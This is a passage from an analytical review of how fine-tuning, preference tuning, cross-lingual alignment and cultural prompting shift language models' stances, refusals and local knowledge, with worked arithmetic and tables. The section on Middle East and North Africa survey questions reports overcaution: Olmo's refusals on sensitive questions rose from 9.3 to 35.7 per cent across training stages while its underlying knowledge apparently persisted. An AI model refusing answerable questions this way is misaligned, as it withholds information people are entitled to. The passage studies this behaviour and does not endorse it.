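"Close" here means within the 95 per cent confidence interval of that point. If a model is neutral on immigration with probability 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.68 afterwards, the drift magnitude for neutrality is 0.38. If the probability gets close to its peak after 90 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

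This drift magnitude and drift time come from the smallest Llama 3 model in the study, which Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot. When they fine-tuned the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that another OpenAI model wrote, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15.

The difference comes from the answers in the two datasets. On these topics, 72 per cent of the WildChat examples were neutral, and most of the neutral examples in a sample were refusals rather than balanced discussions. In Alpaca, 67 per cent of the examples supported the topic. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and probably few have thought about immigration when choosing between the two.

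Preference tuning on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, changed much less. The team tried three methods: PPO, which uses a reward model; DPO, the direct method whose formula appears in the first section; and SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen copy. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is somewhat too strong. In their summary for abortion, immigration and climate change after training on UltraFeedback, 21 of the 27 changes are 0.13 or smaller, but support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and 0.20 under PPO.

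In most preference pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance the value gap. If two answers to a Greek user both say "dial 911" and a rater prefers the more courteous one, training makes the model more courteous but does not correct the number.

To test this explanation, the team built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. With these pairs, DPO shifted the Llama model's positions substantially. On immigration, support rose by 0.53 when the supportive answers ranked higher, and opposition rose by 0.46 when the opposing answers did. For abortion, the increases were 0.84 and 0.90. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

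So preference tuning can change a model's stances, but the usual data contains little that would change them. Datasets such as Community Alignment aim to supply more varied pairs. PPO's stability may also depend on the model's starting point, since the appendix reports much larger PPO changes for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. But those results are hard to use because the appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model, which is almost certainly a copying error.

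### What happens to a minority view

Real fine-tuning data mixes the views of many groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture. They took American survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built training sets in which one group supplied anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the answers. They then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and calculated

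agreement with group A = answers matching A / (answers matching A + answers matching B)

Suppose 70 per cent of the training examples follow group A. If the trained model matches group A on 85 questions and group B on 15, its agreement with group A is 0.85, so it has amplified the majority by 0.15. Every model amplified the majority when it answered directly on questions whose content appeared in training. The models also carried preferences over to questions that the training data did not cover, though less strongly. When they reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data.

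Preference tuning did not easily remove the model's existing leanings. DPO on balanced data left agreement close to where it started, and Liu and colleagues needed DPO data with a clear majority of answers from the other side to bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture, however, brought agreement back to about 0.5, whatever the model had favoured before.

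Preferences also passed from a larger model to smaller ones trained on its answers, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. This matters because developers now often use one model to write training examples for another. The Apertus team took its refusals from an OpenAI model, and Apertus may have picked up some of that model's other preferences too.

All the groups in this experiment were American. If the result also holds for countries, a custom that appears in 20 per cent of the relevant examples would appear in less than 20 per cent of a model's direct answers. A model fine-tuned on data in proportion to population would then still under-represent small communities.

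### The earlier evidence from dialects and national opinion

Researchers suspected much of this before they could follow training step by step. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. The models are now very old, but the study is still useful because it measured dialects, languages and opinions separately.

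To test dialects, the researchers used transcripts of a word game played by speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, and neither may say certain forbidden words. A model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word. The gap between dialects was about 1 percentage point before alignment and as much as 17.1 points afterwards.

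Fine-tuning produced most of this gap, but no group lost accuracy. It raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference tuning then changed little. The starting gap was small partly because the untuned models could hardly play the game. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent for Llama and 8 per cent for Mistral, which left little room for differences between groups. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning added a new ability unequally, not that it destroyed an understanding of Nigerian English.

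To study opinions, Ryan and colleagues compared each model's answers to 245 survey questions with answers from seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 matched Nigeria better than the United States by 2.5 percentage points, but the aligned chat version matched the United States better by 3.5 points. Llama 2 already matched the United States better than Jordan and China, and alignment widened those gaps from 0.3 to 4.5 points and from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The other models moved in the same direction. The match with the United States did not clearly change relative to Germany, Australia and Brazil.

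Fine-tuning improved models' performance in most languages. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages, from Arabic to Telugu, on reading comprehension and on finding answers in a passage. Reading comprehension did not get significantly worse in any language, although the developers had aimed for English assistants. On the second task, the fine-tuning data seems to explain the differences between models. Tülu, a model from the makers of Olmo, improved in six of the nine languages. About 13 per cent of its examples were not in English, mostly because users had shared conversations in other languages. Zephyr, whose data was 99.9 per cent English, got significantly worse in six. Every model got somewhat worse in Bengali, for which Tülu's developers had 71 examples and Zephyr's had none.

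A small amount of multilingual data can therefore greatly improve a model's language skills while its opinions still move towards those of one country. Rystrøm and colleagues similarly found that language skill and cultural fit don't reliably improve together.

### A biased reward model that did little harm

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Starling, one of the Mistral-based assistants. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had the reward model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4 per cent of the other countries. Among 19 countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, it put Britain, Canada and Japan at the top and North Korea at the bottom, much as the Americans did.

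Starling, the assistant that developers trained with this reward model, ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about the merits of countries hardly came up in preference tuning, so the reward model scored few, if any, answers to them. A reward model's bias matters on the subjects that the tuning prompts cover, so a developer checking whether that bias has affected a model needs to look at the prompts as well as the reward model.

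The same study's results are hard to attribute to American raters alone. Human raters supplied the preferences for Llama 2's chat version, but GPT-4 supplied them for Tülu, Zephyr and Starling, and all four models moved towards American opinion. GPT-4 had itself learned from human raters, though. OpenAI reported that the people who ranked answers for its early InstructGPT model were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but most later developers of human preference datasets have not described their raters. Ryan and colleagues tested existing models, each trained on different data, so they couldn't change the raters while holding everything else constant. The evidence that the choice of dataset matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the effect of who does the rating.

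### Knowledge that a model withholds

A local view can also be missing from a model's answers because the model declines to give it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They scored each answer by its distance from the country's average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − country's average| / width of the scale

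On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 2 for a country that averages 3.2 scores 0.6 (1 − 1.2/3). Twenty-nine of the 864 questions were about subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model shows the effect of each stage on these questions.

| After | Refused (%) | Score of the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|
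| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| Preference tuning | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 35.7 | 0.667 |

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training suppress knowledge without erasing it. Further evidence comes from the probabilities a model gave to the survey's answer options as it began to refuse. Across the models, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on the sensitive questions, slightly better than the 0.690 for answers models gave openly.

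The rise in refusals is large, but the evidence about hidden knowledge is weaker. The sensitive set had only 29 questions, and the average advantage of the hidden answers disappeared when the team widened it to 222. The score for the remaining answers could also have stayed stable because the model began refusing questions it would have got wrong. Still, the figures show no sign that preference tuning damaged Olmo's knowledge.

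The distinction affects which repair will work. Eleven of the 29 questions fitted the pattern of suppression; the models often refused to answer them but were fairly accurate when they did. They answered these questions more often when asked how an average Iranian or Egyptian would respond. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately. Rewording those questions will not help, and Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would. Palestine had both the best match on sensitive questions and the highest refusal rate, so a test that scores only the answers given would overstate how well the models serve Palestinians.

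### Which stage does what

A model gets most of its cultural material from pretraining, and gaps in that material persist through later training. Supervised fine-tuning most influences the model's default stance and which users benefit most from its new abilities. The controlled experiments by Bhatia and by Liu support this, and the older results on dialects are consistent with it.

Ordinary preference tuning mostly changes style, because the two answers in a pair seldom disagree about values. It can still make a model refuse more often, as it did with Olmo, and it can change a model's stances when the paired answers do disagree about values. It doesn't necessarily reduce cultural knowledge, since the larger Apertus 1.5 model improved on cultural tests during this stage. The effects of reasoning training are the least understood. Its data contains almost no cultural material, and Olmo's refusals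 rose again in a late stage of this kind, but none of these studies shows whether it makes a model lose knowledge of a custom. None of them tracks a particular norm, such as taarof, from pretraining to the finished model either.

Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The closest evidence from a large closed model is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The paper compares the commercial versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. The two kinds scored similarly on tests of safety and behaviour. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other companies' models, and the tests did not cover culture.

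Fixing the fine-tuning data may also be harder than this result implies. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up post from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the data often works surprisingly poorly. A model may still sound American even if its developer deletes every American-sounding answer from the data.

Results for small open models don't always apply to large closed ones. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions about the Middle East and North Africa barely more often than harmless ones, and its answers were the most accurate of the 26 models. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether better examples, different raters or the model's size made the difference. They also can't repeat Google's comparison on the largest closed models, because the companies that make them don't release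 the pretrained versions. Google could run the taarof role-plays on the models it has already compared.

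## Making a model consistent across languages, and what it costs

Local norms can also fade as a side effect of work unrelated to values. A model may have learned from English text how much of the body is water and still get the question wrong in Korean. To close such gaps, developers use cross-lingual alignment, which makes a model's internal representations of different languages more similar so that what it learned in one is available in the others. A representation is a list of numbers that the model produces from a piece of text and revises at each layer.

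"Alignment" here means matching a model's representations across languages. Unlike value alignment, it doesn't involve choosing values or rules. It still affects how a model handles local norms, because the usual methods treat any difference between languages as an error. For example, "What is the emergency number?" means the same in Greek and English, so a model that represented the two questions identically would give both users the same answer. That answer would probably be 911, because English dominates most training text.

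### Four methods on one model

Han and colleagues measured what a model gains and loses from cross-lingual alignment. They call the change in its accuracy on universal questions "transfer", and the change on culturally adaptive questions "localisation". The universal questions came from Global MMLU and the cultural ones from BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge. BLEnD's questions normally name the country, so the researchers used a model to delete phrases such as "in Greece", leaving only the question's language to indicate the country. They tested the pretrained version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has 48 layers, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

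The simplest of their four methods was supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 English requests and answers and their machine translations into the six languages. Cross-lingual optimisation trained the model on the same data with a variant of direct preference optimisation. For a Korean request, it made the Korean answer more likely and the same answer in English less likely, and did the reverse for English requests. English steering involved no training. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's representations of English questions and of their translations, then added that average to a middle layer while the model answered.

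Middle-layer alignment acts on the representations most directly. It alternates ordinary fine-tuning with training on pairs of translated sentences, for which the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(h, h′)) / Σ exp(cos(h, hᵦ)) ]

where h is the representation of a sentence at the middle layer, h′ that of its translation, and hᵦ that of each candidate sentence in the same batch, over which the sum runs. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a batch has only two candidates, the translation and an unrelated sentence. If the cosine is 0.5 for both, the loss is 0.69. If it is 0.9 for the translation and 0.1 for the other, the loss falls to 0.37. Training therefore moves translations together and other sentences apart. The formula has no term for whether two translated questions ought to have the same answer.

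| Method | Change on universal questions (points) | Change on cultural questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English steering | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on translations | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | +1.9 | −3.4 |
| Middle-layer alignment | +2.3 | −2.7 |

On average, every method raised scores on universal questions and lowered them on cultural ones, and the two methods with the largest gains also had the largest losses. Results varied widely between languages. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered the score by 7.2 points in Arabic but 0.7 in Chinese, and English steering left the Indonesian score unchanged. About 40 per cent of the cultural questions included an option associated with the United States or Britain, and all three trained models chose that option more often as training went on.

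Matching the representations may not have caused the whole loss. The three trained models learned from translated English requests, which contain few local norms. Han and colleagues also used a peak learning rate ten times higher for the two methods with the largest losses than for plain fine-tuning, so those models may have changed more in every respect. English steering avoids both problems because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but its loss was only 0.6 points.

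The universal axis also covers some culture-specific knowledge, because Han and colleagues used the full exam, including the questions about Western culture that Singh and colleagues found. Some of the "transfer" may therefore be improvement on Greek-language questions about America.

### Steering shared and local answers at different layers

Han and colleagues then asked whether the lost answers were still in the model. They used a method from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models often contain local facts but do not give them unprompted. For example, GPT-4o replied "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but gave the right colour when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green.

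Han and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between those two prompts. They took 100 BLEnD questions with and without the country's name, averaged the difference in the model's representations, and added that average when the model answered questions that named no country. In the model fine-tuned on translations, adding this localising vector at layer 20 raised the cultural score from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent, while adding it at layer 28 raised the score to 54.5 per cent. English steering worked best at layer 20. The English and localising vectors were also close to perpendicular at layer 28, so adding one there hardly interferes with the other.

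The proposed repair, Surgical Steering, applies the English vector at layer 20 and the localising vector at layer 28.

| Model | Universal, before → after repair (%) | Cultural, before → after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No cross-lingual alignment | 58.9 → 59.4 | 47.6 → 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning on translations | 59.7 → 60.1 | 46.9 → 54.4 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8 → 61.0 | 44.3 → 50.9 |

After the repair, the worst-affected model answers cultural questions better than the original Gemma did without it. But the same repair helps the original Gemma more, widening the gap between the two from 3.4 to 4.5 points. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance lost in alignment cannot be recovered. The evidence doesn't establish this, because another method might recover answers that one fixed vector could not. The gains are also probably somewhat inflated, because BLEnD builds many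 multiple-choice items from each underlying question, so some test items are likely to resemble the 100 used to make the vector.

Researchers also disagree about which layers matter for culture. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) located the units most important for cultural questions in shallow to middle layers, and found that fine-tuning the parts of a model rich in such units reduced cultural understanding more than fine-tuning other parts. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, found evidence for late layers instead. They decoded a Llama model's provisional answer at every layer, and the country stereotypically linked to the prompt's language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian, became much more frequent in the late layers. These findings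 can both be true if earlier layers store facts about many countries and later layers determine which country's fact the model gives, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

### Whether consistency has to cost local knowledge

A newer group of methods works on the answers instead of the representations. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced direct consistency optimisation, which trains a model to rank possible answers in the same order in every language. In the method's simplest form, an answer's ideal new probability is its original probability in one language multiplied by its translation's original probability in the other, then rescaled. The method raised one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in languages other than English from 58.1 to 67.7 per cent on a translated general-knowledge exam, without any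 correct answers in the training data.

The same arithmetic could do harm on a local question. Suppose a model gives 112 a probability of 0.6 and 911 a probability of 0.4 when asked for the emergency number in Greek, and 0.1 and 0.9 when asked in English. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.06 for 112 and 0.36 for 911, which rescale to 0.14 and 0.86, so the model would now tell Greek speakers to dial 911 instead of 112.

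Developers can avoid training on questions whose answers vary by place, and the harm may then be small. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained on questions with the same right answer everywhere, then tested on GeoMLAMA, a set of questions whose answers often differ by country. Direct consistency optimisation raised some scores and lowered others by as much as 2.6 points. On the questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or Persian, the largest fall for the Qwen model examined was 1.5 points, and one method that treats English as the reference raised accuracy in Persian by 4.2 points.

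This is the best evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, but GeoMLAMA has only 125 questions per language. Training on simple facts also made the models much more consistent about simple facts but hardly changed their consistency on a general exam. Local knowledge may have survived partly because the training had little effect on other kinds of questions. Qi and colleagues suggest that models represent local and universal questions differently, which would keep training on one kind from affecting the other. A simple classifier could distinguish the two using a model's internal state, but it could also do so using only the words in the questions, so the first result may reflect only differences in vocabulary.

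Losses were easier to see when the models wrote their own answers. On open-ended BLEnD questions that did not name a country, most changes in accuracy were below 1 point, but Gemma's accuracy in languages other than English fell from 48.6 to 44.3 per cent after training on common-sense questions. Accuracy fell more often in these languages than in English.

Han's and Qi's results are compatible because Han and colleagues trained every parameter of a base model on general requests originally in English, while Qi and colleagues trained finished assistants on narrow questions chosen to have a single answer. A developer who wants consistency can limit the cultural loss by choosing the training questions carefully, but narrow training also limits the benefit.

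### Spreading local knowledge to other languages

The methods above mostly transfer knowledge from English to other languages. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) hypothesizes that models hold rich cultural knowledge in their local-language representations but fail to retrieve it in English. Its method transfers knowledge in either direction between the two languages.

The researchers had Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, write questions about particular cultures, and translated each question into the local language. The model then answered each question several times in both languages. A separate program measured how similar the answers were within each language, and the researchers treated the language with the more similar answers as the stronger one. They translated its most typical answer and used it as the correct answer in the weaker language. The model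 then compared one of its weaker-language answers with this correct answer and criticised it. The training set had 5,007 examples on culture and 1,668 general ones, each containing the question, the flawed answer, the criticism and the correction.

On BLEnD, the average score for English questions rose from 53.6 to 58.9 per cent, with gains in all 16 regions. When the researchers picked the target answer at random instead of by consistency, the English score still reached 55.9 per cent. Practice in self-criticism therefore explains part of the gain, and choosing the more consistent language explains the rest.

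The average score for questions in local languages barely rose, from 45.7 to 45.9 per cent. Spain's score rose by 9.4 points, while scores fell in Amharic, Assamese, Hausa and Sundanese. Soegeng and colleagues blame a shortage of training data, which is plausible for Assamese and Sundanese, with one cultural example each. But China had 883 examples, so a shortage does not explain why the Chinese score fell from 60.1 to 55.7. The method improved answers about other countries much more for people who ask in English than for people who live in those countries.

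The original Llama's scores also fit the hypothesis poorly. Of the 14 regions other than Britain and the United States, it did better in the local language in only three: Spain, Mexico and South Korea. Consistency is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. If a model always gave the same wrong number for Greece when asked in English, but gave varying answers when asked in Greek, the method would teach it to give the wrong number in Greek too.

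Low scores in a local language can still hide good local knowledge, because the model may simply read the language less well. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two across 13 languages and about 80 models. They estimated each model's ability in the local language and in English, on both cultural and neutral questions, and calculated

knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on neutral questions)

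For Telugu and Nepali, the average model did worse in the local language on both cultural questions (by 0.27) and neutral ones (by 1.22). The knowledge gap is therefore −0.27 − (−1.22), or 0.95 in favour of the local language. The gap was in favour of the local language in 98 per cent of combinations of model and language.

That supports the idea behind *Cross-Lingual Consensus* better than the paper's own baseline does, but the direction of translation may inflate the figure. The neutral questions were translated from an English exam into the local languages, while the cultural questions were translated from local exams into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder for a model, the formula shows a local advantage even where none exists. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

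The uncorrected results that users see are mixed. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared prompts in English and in the local language for seven countries and found that cultural sensitivity averaged 47.5 per cent in both. Scores were higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan.

Most of these tests also concern facts. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) examines norms, such as how appropriate a behaviour is in a given society, and reports that models make societies look more alike than they are. Prompting in the local language reduced this underestimate of variation by 22 to 69 per cent, depending on the model.

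### When language does not identify the place

Han and colleagues chose one country per language. For Arabic they chose Algeria, so a model that answered an Arabic question correctly for Egypt would lose a point for localisation. A test of this kind for English would require choosing one English-speaking country whose answers count as correct.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this ambiguity. They translated 44 questions, such as "When does the tax year end?", into 12 languages, collected the correct answers for 49 places and put the questions to 32 models without naming any place. In languages other than English, 50 per cent of responses gave the American answer, which would fit only 26 per cent of the time by coincidence. Among places that share a language, models favoured those with larger populations: Spain and Mexico over Honduras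 and Bolivia, France over Haiti and Mali, and the United States over Australia and South Africa.

Models gave a correct local answer and added the American one in 17.5 per cent of the open-ended responses. For example, a Korean question about "my" international phone code brought a list with South Korea, the United States and Japan. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5 per cent of responses. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish these two cases because it forces the model to pick one option. Models tuned to follow instructions showed more American bias than their pretrained versions but treated countries that share a language more evenly, mainly because they listed more possible answers. A list is often a reasonable reply to an ambiguous question, and adding an American entry does much less damage than giving a wrong number.

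Relying on the language of the question also fails when the user has said where they come from. Resck and colleagues describe a model that, for the same British user, names Shakespeare when the question is in English and Cervantes when it is in Spanish. To reduce this switching, they asked three models everyday questions in eight languages, took the answer given in most languages, and trained each model to prefer it in all eight. Agreement between answers in different languages, corrected for chance, rose from 0.58 to 0.66 for a Gemma model and from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama.

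After training for consistency, Llama lost 7.8 points of cultural knowledge about the countries in the training data, Gemma lost 1.6, and a small Qwen model lost almost none. When the researchers gave Llama a nationality, its answers matched that country 43 per cent of the time, down from 50, so they were more consistent but less suited to the user. A softer version of the training recovered most of both losses. Resck and colleagues warn that someone could use such training to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend it only where the user's stated identity settles which culture applies, and they advise checking before release which countries the answers favour.

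## Tuning a model to match a national culture

Developers who know where a user comes from commonly fit a model's answers to that place by naming the country in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on answers from people there. Researchers usually judge both methods by how closely the model's survey answers match those of real respondents. Both often improve the match, but they can leave a model giving nearly the same answer for everyone.

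### Naming the country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) call the first remedy cultural prompting in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer ten survey questions as an average person born and living in a given country. They then placed the answers on a map of cultural values, with one axis from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression.

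With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's on this map and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming the country cut the average distance across 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71 per cent of them. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose to 2.43. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were too close together, near the middle of almost every scale.

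Newer models also respond only modestly to a country's name. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in the languages of 13 countries. They tried the question alone, a prompt giving the user's country, an instruction to answer as a person from that country, and a request to predict how such a person would answer. For each they calculated

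improvement = distance from the country's answers with a plain English question − distance with the new prompt

where distances run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

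The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompts closed only about a fifth of the gap. The study's totals imply that it used one answer per question for each country and prompt. A single answer can't match a population that disagrees, so no prompt could have closed the gap completely. Models did best on questions about religion, gender roles and work, and worse on questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

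GPT-5.4 improved more than twice as much when it predicted an answer as when it played a role, so a role-play test can understate a model's knowledge of a country. The weak effect of language seems to conflict with the results of Liu, Kaneko and Chu, but their models gave a percentage for each option, which is closer to prediction than to role-play.

### Training on survey answers

*Aligned but Flattened* tests the second remedy on six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan, Bolivia and the United States. They trained each model on the answers of 20 people per country and tested it on 80 per country, using 31 questions, each worded three ways. Every prompt was in English, gave one person's country, region, sex, age, education, social class and marital status, and told the model to answer as that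 person.

The study scores the similarity of two answers, a and b, by soft accuracy, which gives partial credit on ordered scales:

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (N − 1) if the N options have an order

S(a, b) = 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ, for all other questions

Two averages then describe a model, both multiplied by 100:

alignment = average of S(model's answer for a person, that person's real answer)

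diversity = average of [1 − S(model's answer for one person, model's answer for a person from another country)]

Suppose a Nigerian chose option 2 on a four-point scale and the model, playing that person, chose option 3. The model's answer counts as 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, in the alignment average. If the model also chooses option 3 for a New Zealander, the two identical answers add nothing to diversity.

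Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 2 and 11.9 for Mistral. Diversity fell sharply in every one.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Matched the most common human answer (%), before → after | Different answers used per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9 → 47.6 | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8 → 57.7 | 2.06 → 1.51 |
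| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6 → 56.5 | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6 → 55.6 | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5 → 52.3 | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2 → 54.8 | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | 50.0 | 3.61 |

The researchers also trained each model without the American and Australian respondents' data. Diversity again fell below 11 for every model, and to 0.5 for Gemma 2, so those data can't be the cause of the drop.

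*Aligned but Flattened* attributes the fall to majority anchoring, in which a model settles on the most common human answer. When the survey asked how often people attend religious services, for example, 39 per cent chose the most common of seven options, and the fine-tuned models mostly gave that one. The table only partly supports this explanation, because it shows a loss of variety more clearly than a preference for the majority answer. After training, several models used little more than one answer per question, but that answer was the most common human one only about half the time.

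### Why one answer scores better than the real mix

The alignment score favours a model that repeats itself. Suppose people split 50/30/20 over three unordered options, and nothing in a person's description hints at which one they chose. A model that always gives the majority answer is right half the time and scores 0.50. A model that answers in the same proportions as the people scores

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

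The second model represents the population exactly but scores 12 points lower than the first. It would score lower with any uneven split, because its score, the sum of the squared shares, is a weighted average of the shares and so is less than the largest share.

On an ordered scale, the median answer has the highest expected score, because the expected score falls as the average distance between the model's answer and people's answers grows. If more than half of people's answers lie to one side of the model's answer, moving it one step towards them brings it closer to more answers than it moves away from, so the average distance falls. The score stops improving when neither side has more than half of the answers.

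| How the model answers | Unordered options, split 50/30/20 | Four-point scale, split 40/20/25/15 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the people | 0.380 | 0.595 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| Always the median answer | – | 0.683 |

A person's description usually reveals too little about their opinion for varied answers to score well. Hu and Collier, cited in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), found that details such as age, sex and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in most subjective tasks. The best guess can also be the same for two countries that differ. If answers split 50/30/20 in one country and 45/35/20 in the other, a model that knows both splits still scores highest by giving the first answer for everybody.

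This arithmetic explains why a flattened model can look well aligned, but it doesn't fully explain why training flattens it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model probabilities, so with enough examples from the 50/30/20 country, it should learn to give the first option a probability of about 0.5. *Aligned but Flattened* recorded only each model's most probable answer, so an option that leads 50 to 30 is recorded 100 per cent of the time. Sampling answers according to their probabilities might restore some of the spread.

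The method of choosing answers can't explain the whole fall in variety, though, because the researchers tested the original models the same way and those models' answers varied more from person to person. Fine-tuning therefore made the models less responsive to the person they were playing. Some of the lost variety was probably error, because the models' answers matched real people's more closely as variety fell.

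One result fits neither majority anchoring nor the scoring rule. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. *Aligned but Flattened* suggests that the models defaulted to an answer close to most people's. But an option chosen by more than half of respondents is both the most common answer and the median, so "Trust somewhat" would have scored higher. The researchers had picked training respondents partly to keep the answers varied, which may have changed the mix of answers the models learned.

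### When the majority is the training target

Some methods deliberately train a model toward a country's majority views. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned each country's dominant answers to 62 survey questions into statements of its norms, then trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A reply earned +1 if it supported one of the country's statements, −1 if it contradicted any of them, and 0 if it was evasive or unrelated. A reply that gave both the usual Turkish view and a dissenting Turkish view could therefore lose a point.

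The method still improved the match with the full distribution of answers, a measure that doesn't favour a single answer as soft accuracy does. For one model trained on nine countries together, this score rose for all nine, from 70.8 to 83.8 for Iraq and from 74.4 to 84.7 for the United States. The original model's answers were so far from those given in these countries that moving towards the majority answers also brought it closer to the full range of opinion.

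A correction for one group can spread to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked models to rate how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They tested 63 combinations of country, sex, age and education. Without any cultural training, Gemma 3 answered 7 for almost all of them. The Polish model Bielik's answers varied more, but for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education it answered 5 in 90 per cent of cases, while 37 per cent of actual men in that group chose 10.

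The researchers fine-tuned Bielik on the most common answers of the five groups it matched worst, all of them American, using only questions unrelated to religion. Its distance from those groups on the question about God fell by an average of 16.8 per cent. For the 23 Chinese groups, whose members mostly give low answers, the distance grew by 50.2 per cent. For Slovak groups, whose average is close to the American one, it fell by 10.4 per cent. After training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all made up of older Chinese people.

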